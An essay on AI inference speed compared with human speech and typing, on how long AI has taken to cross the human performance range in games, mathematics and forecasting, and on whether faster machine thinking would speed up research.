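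In February, the start-up Taalas announced a chip that runs Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, at 17,000 tokens a second. Taalas builds the weights into the circuits, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them. Heise's *AI inference cast in silicon* measured almost 16,000 tokens a second in its own test, and lists 1,936 for the same model on Cerebras hardware and 230 on a recent Nvidia GPU. At 17,000 tokens a second, each token takes 59 microseconds, which is less than Erdil allowed for a single efficient multiplication.

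However, the chip can run only this one model, which dates from 2024 and is small enough to run on a hobbyist's computer, though very slowly. Taalas also stores the weights at low precision, which makes the answers somewhat worse. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, the company's announcement, Bajic says Taalas can turn a new model into a chip in two months and plans to do so with a leading model this winter. Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* gives a simulated speed of about 12,000 tokens a second for DeepSeek R1, a model with 671 billion weights.

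Nvidia now also sells hardware with on-chip memory, based on technology from the company Groq. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report from an August chip conference, gives a speed of 3,431 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B, again measured by Artificial Analysis. The test ran one request at a time on a private service, which gives the highest speed the hardware can reach. Each chip holds only about half a gigabyte, so this medium-sized model needs about 62 chips, and the largest models would need thousands.

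In December, Amazon announced a system that divides the work between two kinds of chip. According to Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* (2026), one kind reads the request, and the other, which keeps the weights in on-chip memory, writes the answer. Amazon says its model Ergo reaches up to 2,200 tokens a second this way, compared with just over 400 on the first kind alone. HeadTopics' *Amazon Unveils Trainium4 and Trainium3SR to Challenge Nvidia in AI Chips* gives Ergo's size as 1.1 trillion weights, about the same as Kimi's, and Ergo is more than twice as fast. Like Ultrafast mode, it is available only as a limited preview.

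Cerebras' newest system runs GPT-OSS-120B, a mid-sized open model, at more than 4,400 tokens a second, according to Techzine's *Cerebras launches CS-4 for faster AI inference*. The company's *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026) sets a 2027 target of up to 5,000 tokens a second on models as large as Sol, but Cerebras hasn't yet shown that it can reach that speed on models of that size.

### Speed, size and cost

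Fast memory alone isn't enough to make a model fast. According to another Tom's Hardware report from the same conference, 128 of the Jalapeño AI chips OpenAI designed could together read a trillion-weight model more than 2,000 times a second. The model's actual speed on these chips is far lower.

Much of the difference comes from the time that chips spend waiting for each other. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, models this for ordinary GPUs. After each multiplication, the chips that share the work must combine their results before any of them can go on. In the simplest version of the model, the time per token is

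L × 4 × 2 microseconds × (√N − 1) + S ÷ (N × B)

where L is the number of layers, N the number of chips, S the size of the weights in bytes and B the number of bytes each chip can read per second. The 4 is the number of successive multiplications in a layer, counting some that the 2024 calculation left out. Adding chips makes the second part smaller, because each chip has fewer weights to read, but it makes the first part larger. For Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers and 140 gigabytes of weights, the formula gives these results on H100s:

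| Chips | Reading weights (milliseconds) | Waiting for other chips (milliseconds) | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.2 | 0.3 | about 45 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 1.2 | about 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | about 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 5.8 | about 160 |

Beyond 26 chips, extra hardware makes the model slower, so even an owner with unlimited money couldn't get past about 235 tokens a second with this method.

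Larger models are slower. With the number of chips that minimizes delay, the delay per token grows roughly with L^(2/3) × S^(1/3), where L is the number of layers and S is the model's size. Designers give larger models more layers, with L growing roughly as the fourth root of S. The delay therefore grows roughly with the square root of the model's size (1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2), and a model 100 times as large takes about ten times as long per token. Google's measurements on its own chips fit this well. The shortest delays for its PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds. If the first AGI is much larger than today's models, it could be slower than they are on the same hardware.

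Developers can also get more than one token from each pass of the large model. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those before the first one it rejects. If each token has an 80% chance of being accepted, a draft of four yields about three tokens per pass on average. Erdil finds that the technique roughly doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at a similar cost.

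With speculative decoding included, a fuller version of the model gives a maximum of 122 tokens a second for Llama 3.1 405B on H100s. Cerebras, whose chips have a different design, reports 969 for the same Llama model. Newer GPUs had brought much smaller gains. Erdil estimates that the maximum for Llama 3 70B without speculative decoding rose only from 105 to 152 tokens a second over three generations of Nvidia chips. The big jump in serial speed therefore came from the different design, and the formula does not reliably predict how fast such designs can run.

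Most customers don't buy the maximum speed, because it costs too much. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erdil estimates that the best value is 61 tokens a second, half the maximum, at $1.31 per million tokens. But customers seem to care a lot about speed. To match companies' actual prices, he had to assume that a token's value rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so a token that arrives twice as fast is worth about eight times as much. Cerebras told VentureBeat that its prices are in the middle to upper part of the range for GPUs, but that it can't serve Kimi and six other large models at the same time, so only a few customers can have its speed at present.

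One of Erdil's readers suggested that hardware with a separate multiplying circuit for every weight might run a brain-like network about a million times faster than a brain. The reader calculated that, for a model with 175 billion weights, such hardware would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100. Erdil replied that a device with 10^15 of these circuits would cover around two square kilometres, and that signal delays would then limit it to about 300,000 cycles a second, only 300 times the reader's figure for the brain. The reader answered that designers could divide the device into thousands of chips, each with its own clock.

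The essayist Gwern, in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, lists ten less extreme ways to reduce delays. Developers could train models to reason in fewer words, or design programming languages in which a whole program takes a handful of tokens. They could merge layers, run several short attempts at once and keep the best, or cool the chips enough to run them at a much higher clock speed. They could also build a model's weights into a chip, as Taalas has since done. Gwern starts from a demonstration in which a model wrote a program in 1.5 seconds, and wouldn't be surprised if all these improvements together cut this to about 10 milliseconds.

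That would be 150 times faster. Gwern is guessing, and some of the changes would make the model less capable unless developers found ways to compensate. Taalas's chip supports the part about hardware. It runs the same model almost nine times as fast as Cerebras's chip, although part of that comes from lower precision. Gwern's more general point, that no law of nature limits a human-level AI to human speed, is hard to dispute.

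### Compared with speech and typing

Erdil equates 50 tokens a second with about 20 words a second, or 0.4 words per token. This ratio is cautious, since a common rule of thumb for English prose is 0.75 words per token, which would nearly double the figures below. The last column compares each speed with ordinary conversational speech, at 150 words a minute.

| Model and hardware | Weights | Tokens a second | Words a second | Multiple of speaking speed |
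|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical large model, 2024 | varies | 50 | 20 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | trillions | 750 | 300 | 120 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 1 trillion | 981 | 390 | 160 |
| Ergo on Amazon's new system | 1.1 trillion | 2,200 | 880 | 350 |
| Gemma 4 on Nvidia's Groq hardware | 31 billion | 3,431 | 1,400 | 550 |
| GPT-OSS on Cerebras's newest system | 120 billion | 4,400 | 1,800 | 700 |
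| Llama 3.1 on Taalas's chip | 8 billion | 17,000 | 6,800 | 2,700 |

Typing is slower than speech. An advanced typist writes two words a second, according to Zheng and Meister's review, so Sol in Ultrafast mode writes 150 times as fast. Erdil puts quick typing at one word a second, which would make Sol 300 times as fast.

All of these ratios are far below the ten-million-fold lead of a processor's clock over a neuron. Sol's lead over a speaker is about 80,000 times smaller than that, and the lead of Taalas's chip is almost 4,000 times smaller. Taalas's chip comes within a factor of four of the 10,000-fold speed-up that Yudkowsky and Soares think is physically possible for a digital mind, but it runs a small model that is far less capable than a person. The fastest of the largest models is a few hundred times faster than speech.

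### Time to finish a task

Most leading AI models, like people, do some thinking that doesn't appear in their answers. They write a long passage of reasoning first, so the answer can arrive much later than the table suggests.

VentureBeat's figures for Kimi K2.6 show how much reading and reasoning can slow a response. In a typical programming request, the model reads 10,000 tokens, reasons and then writes a 500-token answer. At 981 tokens a second, writing the answer alone would take half a second, but the whole request took 5.6 seconds on Cerebras hardware. Counting only the words in the answer, that is about 36 words a second, or 14 times speaking speed instead of 160 times. On the official service of Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, the same request took 163.7 seconds, or 1.2 words a second, about as fast as someone typing.

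A person would also have to read the request before answering, though. Epoch AI says developers once used 10 tokens a second as a rough human reading speed. At that rate, reading a 10,000-token request would take almost 17 minutes, and an advanced typist would need nearly two more minutes to type the answer. Even if the person didn't stop to think, Kimi would be about 200 times as fast on Cerebras hardware and about 7 times as fast on the official service. But a programmer who already knew the code could skip most of the reading, which would make the gap much smaller.

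Longer tasks gain less from faster tokens. Cerebras compared Ultrafast mode with the standard service on GDPval, a set of professional tasks in fields such as law, finance and engineering. Sol finished the tasks 5.6 times as fast, not 14 times. It was 6.9 times as fast on the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam, where it spends more of its time generating tokens. Part of each task evidently didn't speed up, perhaps because the model had to wait for other programs to run. If the tokens really did come 14 times as fast, that part took about 12% of the original time on the professional tasks, and even a model that generated tokens instantly would finish them less than nine times as fast as the standard service. In research, waiting for experiments could slow a model much more.

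These tests compare Sol with itself, so they don't show how much faster it is than a lawyer or an engineer.

Models can sometimes do without written reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff of Redwood Research, estimates that without it, GPT-5.5 correctly answers half of the questions that take people about three minutes. At 50 tokens a second, a ten-token answer takes a fifth of a second, which is about 900 times faster than a person. This leaves out the time the model needs to read the question, but it suggests that a single forward pass can replace a lot of human thought.

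A model's speed advantage may disappear on the hardest problems it can solve. Erdil points out that in 1997 an ordinary home computer could match the best human chess players only if it had far more time than they did. Another reader doubted that a program with extra time could have beaten people given the same extra time, because people used long thinking times better than programs did. On either view, chess programs had no speed advantage when they first approached the level of a champion.

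The first AGI could be in the same position. If it has to write a million tokens of reasoning to solve a problem that takes a person an hour, it will need about five and a half hours at 50 tokens a second. The same model would need about 22 minutes at 750 tokens a second.

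## How long AI takes to cross the human range

An AI could take years to improve from an ordinary person's level to the best person's, even if it writes hundreds of times faster than people do. The history of AI on particular tasks gives some idea of how long. Researchers measure the crossing by choosing a task that both people and machines attempt, setting one score for a beginner and another for the best living player, and finding the year when a machine first passed each.

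AI Impacts (2020) did this for several tasks and found that most of the crossings took decades.

| Task | Lower bar | Upper bar | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Best player | about 50 |
| Go | Beginner | Best player | over 30 |
| English draughts | Beginner | Best player | over 30 |
| StarCraft (a video game) | Beginner | High professional | about 20 |
| ImageNet (naming what is in a photo) | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 |

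### Chess from 1957 to 2006

Chess has unusually good records, because Elo ratings put people and programs on a common scale. A beginner has a rating of about 800, an average player 1500 and a professional 2200. The highest rating anyone had reached by 2020 was Magnus Carlsen's 2882.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) measures from 1957, the year of the Bernstein program, the first complete chess program. A chart by Moravec shows a machine rated about 800 in that year, while another chart shows one rated above 1000 by about 1950. Neither chart gives a source, so the start date could be off by several years.

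It is unclear exactly when chess programs surpassed the best human players. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but the weaker player can win a short match. AI Impacts uses 2006 as the end date, when a program called Rybka reached a rating of 2902, higher than any human rating through 2020. By that measure, crossing the human range took 49 years. But programs and people are rated on separate lists, and a lead of 20 points is too small to fix the exact year.

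*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives an intermediate data point, a home chess computer that reached a rating of 1631 in 1984. If ratings rose steadily between these dates, machines passed the average player in about 1980 and reached professional level in about 1994. They took another 12 years to get from the level of an ordinary professional to that of the best player in history.

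Machines gained about 31 points a year up to 1984 and about 58 a year from then until 2006. Over the next 14 years, when no human could match them, they gained about 47 a year. Like the train in Bostrom's metaphor, they didn't stop or slow down much at the human level, but they took 49 years to cross the human range.

### How the bars move the dates

Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found rough estimates that Go programs were better than beginners by 1987. She dates the end of the crossing to 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. Their three games are weak evidence that AlphaGo was the better player, but a new version that October beat the old one in 89 games out of 100. Under the usual assumptions behind ratings, the new version was better than Ke Jie even if he would have won almost nine games in ten against the old one.

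Go programs spent most of those thirty years getting from beginner to strong amateur. According to Slate Star Codex, no program had beaten a professional in an even game by September 2015, and six months later AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol 4–1. Measured from professional level, this crossing would be one of the fastest on record.

The human range is poorly measured in image recognition. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) sets the lower bound at a 19% error rate, the median for five staff and friends, and the upper bound at 5.1%, the error rate of a single trained annotator. The best program passed the lower bound in 2012 and the upper bound in 2015. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats the same 5.1% as the average human level and requires half that error rate for superhuman performance, which moves the end of the crossing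 to 2017. Nobody labels photos competitively, so a real champion might have made fewer errors than the annotator.

The same essay gives 18 years for limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker, counting from 1997, when a program called Loki played better than average, to 2015, when Cepheus became practically unbeatable. No person is unbeatable, so this endpoint is above the human range. Polaris, a program from 2007, had already beaten a team of professionals. Measured to that win, the crossing took about ten years.

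### Why the crossings were slow

Alexander had believed in Yudkowsky's scale, with its tiny gap between an ordinary person and Einstein, until he saw Grace's data. On Slate Star Codex he considers several explanations for the data. The first is Grace's own argument that harmful mutations can make people differ a lot, no matter how hard brains are to design. He likes it, but he thinks it doesn't explain why the gap between a mouse and an ordinary person wouldn't still be vastly larger than the one between that person and Einstein.

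Perhaps people are bad at chess because brains evolved for other things. Alexander imagines a girl whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it manages a couple of operations a second. A poor chess player may be using the brain in a similarly roundabout way, and may play almost as badly as possible. This fits the fact that the first complete chess program was already about as good as a beginner.

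Alexander's counterexample is driving. Brains evolved to spot objects and steer around them, yet the driverless cars of the late 2010s seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best. Even if such cars have since overtaken careful drivers, they spent years within the human range. So using the brain for a task it didn't evolve to do may explain part of the range of human skill in chess, but it can't be the general explanation.

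Another possibility is that, even within a single task, AI is better than people at some parts and worse at others. Driverless cars, for example, had quicker reflexes than people but coped badly with ice. Alexander agrees, but finds it odd that the average of such strengths and weaknesses falls within the human range so often. A reader answered that people only hold contests in which both sides have a chance, so they don't race an accountant against a spreadsheet. Another reader pointed out that this explains why we find machines at the human level in these contests, but not why they stay there for decades.

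That leaves the possibility that the human range of intelligence really is enormous. Alexander imagines an IQ scale for all animals, on which a mouse scores 10, a chimp 20, a village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI that started at zero and gained 4 points a year would pass the chimp after 5 years and the village idiot after 12.5, then take another 37.5 years to reach Einstein. Alexander compares the human range to that of whales, which differ from one another in size by more than a bacterium differs from an elephant.

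There is little evidence for such a scale. One measure of brain size relative to body size gives 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimps and 7.5 for people. The step from mouse to chimp is larger as a ratio (fivefold against threefold), while the step from chimp to person is larger as a difference (5 points against 2). Alexander's own objections rule out his other explanations, and he holds this one mainly because he can't think of a better one. It also worries him, because if evolution increased intelligence so much in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design works.

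AI could still cross a wide human range quickly, because progress can speed up. Suppose the progress in chess came from processors doubling in speed every 18 months, which would make them about seven billion times faster over 49 years. If computing for AI gets four times cheaper every year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the same gain takes about 16 years on a fixed budget. If prices fall 13-fold a year, the rate Roodman found, it takes about 9 years. Better chess programs also contributed to the progress, so including their effect would lengthen both estimates, while growing budgets would shorten them.

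### Mathematics since 2021

Mathematics is the best test of whether general models cross the human range faster than the old game programs did. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* traces OpenAI's progress from 2021, when the company gave a set of school word problems to children aged nine to twelve and to a model. The children scored 60% and the model 55%. By 2023 that test was easy for OpenAI's best model, which scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American university entrance exam. On the hardest problems in a set from high-school competitions, the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 23% in mid-2023 to 95% at the end of 2024.

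The next steps were the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, on which a model got full marks, and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where one reached gold-medal standard in July 2025 with 35 points out of 42. The examination result is easy to convert into a human rank. When Mark Chen, now OpenAI's chief research officer, took the exam at school, 9 of the 8,586 entrants got full marks, and the entrants as a whole were already a select group.

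Two tests measure later progress. Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of original problems whose answers a computer can check. Professors and postdocs wrote most of its hardest level, Tier 4, often by doing a few weeks of research and condensing the result into one question. First Proof, a project by research mathematicians, requires full proofs of results that its organisers have proved but not yet published.

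| Date | Best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 | First Proof problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | about 5% | no test yet |
| January–February 2026 | 31% | 2 of 10 |
| June 2026 | 88% | 6 or 7 of 10 |
| September–October 2026 | 97.6% | 9 of 10 |

量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news article, gives the first and last Tier 4 scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* gives the January score, and its *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives the June score. The early scores may be a little low, because in June Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7. GPT-6 Astra solved the last of the problems 14 months after Tier 4 came out. Epoch had written at the release that AI might take decades to solve some of them.

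First Proof uses new problems in each round, so the rounds may differ in difficulty. The February figure is for public models and comes from The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI believed that an unreleased model had solved five or six problems, but human experts had worked alongside it. The June result is from Howlett (2026), *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. In the October round, First Proof (2026) gave each system 24 hours without human help. The winner was ProofCouncil, software that runs GPT-6 Astra many times. It cost $1,888 for the ten problems, while Astra alone solved seven for $36.

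AI also began to solve previously unsolved problems. In January 2026, AI attempts on the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős succeeded only 1% to 2% of the time, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the 1946 unit distance conjecture, and in July, Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions.

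In October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved about 6% of them, at a cost of very roughly $100 to $1,000 each. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November.

In about five years, AI went from the level of a primary-school child to finding results that no mathematician had found, a tenth of the time it took in chess. A typical adult is near the bottom of this range, probably between the school problems of 2021 and the SAT of 2023, so AI took about three to five years to go from typical to best human performance. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, calls AI "superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems".

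Mathematicians also have to explain their solutions to other people, and AI may still be inside the human range at that task. First Proof's reviewers thought that only 4 of Astra's 10 answers cited earlier work adequately, and a third of ProofCouncil's answers got negative average marks. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines of computer-checked code. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that an attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and quotes the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł complaining that the proof doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true.

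### Scores and percentiles

Most adults would score zero on Tier 4, and so might many mathematicians outside their own field, since each problem took a specialist weeks to devise. Even a model that scores 5% would therefore outscore most adults. The rise from 5% to 97.6% took place mostly or entirely above the typical person's level, and possibly above the level of any one person working alone.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam are also hard to place within the human range, because its expert questions span many disciplines and no one is an expert in them all. The best model scored 8% in the paper that introduced the test in early 2025, and Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The later model could use tools, so the two scores aren't fully comparable. Even 8% may have been more than most people could score, and neither result has been ranked against human scores.

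A low score can lead to the opposite mistake, underestimating AI relative to humans. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) reports a test of five models on 68 open problems, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra scored 3% and the other four scored zero. These scores are far below the 97.6%, but as of August 2026 mathematicians had not solved any of the problems either.

Percentage scores also distort how fast a model appears to improve. If a test has a few easy problems, many of medium difficulty and a few very hard ones, a steadily improving model's score will rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. To determine when AI crosses the human range on a test, researchers need scores on the same test from people of known ability, tested under similar conditions. Most benchmarks for general models lack such scores. ARC-AGI-3, whose games had about 500 human testers, is an exception.

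### Forecasting, with people on the same scale

Predicting world events is another exception. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares models with members of the public and with superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. Someone who gives 80% to an event that occurs scores 0.04, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

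Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, found in October 2025 that superforecasters scored 0.081, GPT-4.5 0.101 and the older GPT-4 0.131, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions (lower is better). A year earlier the public's median forecast had beaten every model, but by then about 20 entries were ahead of it. The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 was larger than the remaining gap to the superforecasters, and if the trend continued, models would match them in November 2026.

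Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* dates parity to July. That means AI took between nine months and just under two years to go from the level of the median member of the public to that of the best forecasters. The institute cautions that its superforecasters last took part in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on today's questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* stresses the same problem and adds that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment has a commercial interest in making it because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

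A live contest supports the institute. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup, which ended in September. In February, Metaculus (2026), which runs the contest, had projected that AI would not pass its professional forecasters until mid-2027.

AI seems to have caught up with human forecasters by doing more research. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster writes that he still thinks AI's judgement is generally worse than people's, but that it can do a week of his research in half an hour, including reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. AI is weaker on questions where research helps less. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, experts think it is still worse than superforecasters at conditional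 questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

AI might also cross this range quickly and then stop improving. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses Daniel Reeves's argument that people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. In a 2010 study, Reeves and colleagues found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% to 6% on sports results and film revenues. Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters at about 70%. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained forecasters hasn't been refuted, since matching them isn't outperforming them, but AI would now have to improve much less to refute it than it would have in 2025.

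### Forecasts of AI itself

Most forecasts underestimated the speed of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median forecast of about 2054 for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. AI did so in September 2026. Todd was more optimistic than most, but still gave this only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He also expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September.

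Todd gives several reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often predicted something between the fast trend and the older, slower one. He treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as a small step, when it can take as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He also thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. This is close to Byrnes's view of language models, but in mathematics AI crossed that gap in about a year.

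Forecasters did better outside the tests. Most expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there haven't been any. They were also closer on some measures of use. The typical forecast was that AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. The 2054 answer therefore isn't typical, and it doesn't show that every expected crossing will arrive decades early.

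### Which tasks get into the record

The historical record probably exaggerates how long AI takes to cross the human range. Nearly all the tasks listed in AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* are games, which people have rated for decades and which small teams worked on with little money. One of Alexander's readers noticed a subtler bias. People compare themselves with machines when the two are close, and at any given moment this is most likely for tasks with a wide human range.

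This effect can be strong. Suppose AI crosses the human range in 2 years on half of all tasks and in 50 years on the other half, with starting dates spread evenly over time. Of the tasks on which AI is currently at the human level, 96% (50 out of every 52) will be slow ones. The average crossing time is 48 years for these tasks, compared with 26 years for all tasks.

The recent record is biased the other way, towards fast crossings. If a model first matched a beginner at some task in 2021, that task can be on a list of completed crossings today only if the crossing took five years or less. Slower crossings are still in progress. Companies also announce their successes and not their failures. This was one of the mathematician Terence Tao's complaints that Adamczewski and Bloom set out to answer by fixing the problems and the budget in advance. Developers can also train models most easily on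 work that a computer can mark, which favours mathematics over work such as running a school.

Physical skill is the clearest case where AI has barely begun to cross the human range. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* rates machines below people at handling objects, except in specific tasks. Robots' slow progress at jobs such as folding laundry is a better guide to how long AI will take to cross the human range in plumbing than AI's progress in mathematics. The same paper estimates that programs took more than 47 years to summarise texts as well as a beginner and another 14 to reach the level of the average person, and even then the summaries were unreliable.

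## Whether faster thinking would bring faster progress

People did nearly all the research behind AI's progress in chess and mathematics. If AI takes over that research and thinks hundreds of times faster than they did, it might get from the human level to superintelligence in much less time. In 2008 the technology writer Kevin Kelly coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve research problems. Kelly argued that nobody could work out how cells age just by thinking about what biologists already know, because someone has to grow the cells and watch them.

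The computer designer Gene Amdahl described a similar limit for computer programs in 1967. Applied to research, Amdahl's law is

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

where p is the share of a project's time that goes on thinking and s is how many times faster the thinking becomes. Suppose a project takes ten years, eight of them thinking and two waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks 1,000 times faster gets through the eight years of thought in about three days, but the experiments still take two years. The whole project is about 5 times as fast.

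| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 |

Very fast thinking matters most in fields where the work is almost all thought, such as pure mathematics. In drug development, where patients need time to respond to treatment, an AI that thinks 1,000 times faster than a human may not develop drugs much sooner than one that thinks 100 times faster.

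The formula assumes that everything except the thinking stays the same. A laboratory with enough equipment could run twenty experiments at once instead of one after another, but then nobody could use the first result to choose the second experiment.

### Fewer experiments

A better thinker might also need fewer experiments. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, cites general relativity as an example. It reports a view among physicists that the observations of the day didn't require the theory, and that without Einstein it might have come much later. If people often miss discoveries that existing data would support, a cleverer AI could skip a lot of laboratory work. The essay leaves open whether a superintelligent AI would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people at AI research. It adds that a million Einsteins on one project would spend much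 of their time on routine work or waiting for results.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI chooses experiments. It has eight AI research tasks, in areas such as selecting training data for language models. The model under test decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a second AI, the same in every run, writes the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on a single H100 chip and runs one experiment at a time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task serves as the standard.

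Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Because the experiments run in sequence, this efficiency shortens the wait for results. In the ten-year project, it would cut the two years of experiments to about ten months and raise the overall speedup from 5 times to 11 times.

The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. After another year at that rate, the ten-year project would take about three weeks. But the trend is based on less than a year of data, and the tasks measured involve waiting for a computer rather than for cells to grow.

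Part of the improvement may come from thinking more between experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking instead of sitting idle, its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, though the uncertainty range included no gain. Models are also getting better at predicting the results of experiments, and a researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. Models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction, and on the present trend they would close 90% of it by October 2030.

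Other results are less impressive. The quality of the models' final solutions, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of these solutions, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. The human experts' solutions had none either, so this may reflect the tasks as much as the models. Real research often lacks a clear score, and two models became roughly half as efficient when they no longer knew how their work would be scored, although four tasks were too few to be sure of the size of the drop.

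TasteVal also doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. Anthropic's TASTE test comes closer. It contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the model has to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Human researchers would agree with the official answers an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But TASTE only measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong about which proposal would work.

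Speeding up one part of the work can raise output by much less. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity at software companies by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. Amdahl's law would give these numbers if coding were about 36% of the work of producing a release. That estimate is rough, since 180% is the top of the range and some of the extra code may have been of little use.

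AI could also take over much of the rest of the work on a release, including deciding what to build and checking that it works. A clinical trial is a different kind of bottleneck because it takes time no matter who runs it, and AI research has bottlenecks of both kinds.

### When AI does the research on AI

In his 2014 book, Bostrom expresses the speed of AI progress as a ratio:

rate of improvement = effort ÷ difficulty

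Bostrom calls the skilled design effort that goes into improving the system "optimization power" and the difficulty of improving it "recalcitrance". Once AI does most of the design work, effort grows as the AI gets better. If difficulty stayed constant, the AI's ability would grow exponentially. If difficulty rose in proportion to ability, the AI would improve by the same amount every year.

The ratio is hard to apply because neither quantity has an obvious unit. Economic models of AI research instead use software efficiency, the amount of AI work a given computer can do, which is easier to measure. In these models, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles.

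Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and software efficiency doubles r times whenever total research doubles. Each time efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. If r is 2, a doubling of efficiency requires total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/2), or about 1.41. Each doubling therefore takes 1.41 times as much research as the last, but twice as many researchers do it, so it takes 0.71 times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. When r is 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long, so progress slows down.

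| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.7 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years |

A six-month doubling time for software efficiency is close to the recent pace. Genewein and colleagues report estimates that efficiency grows three- to sixfold a year, so it doubles every five to eight months. Ten doublings would let the same computers run about 1,000 times as many AI researchers.

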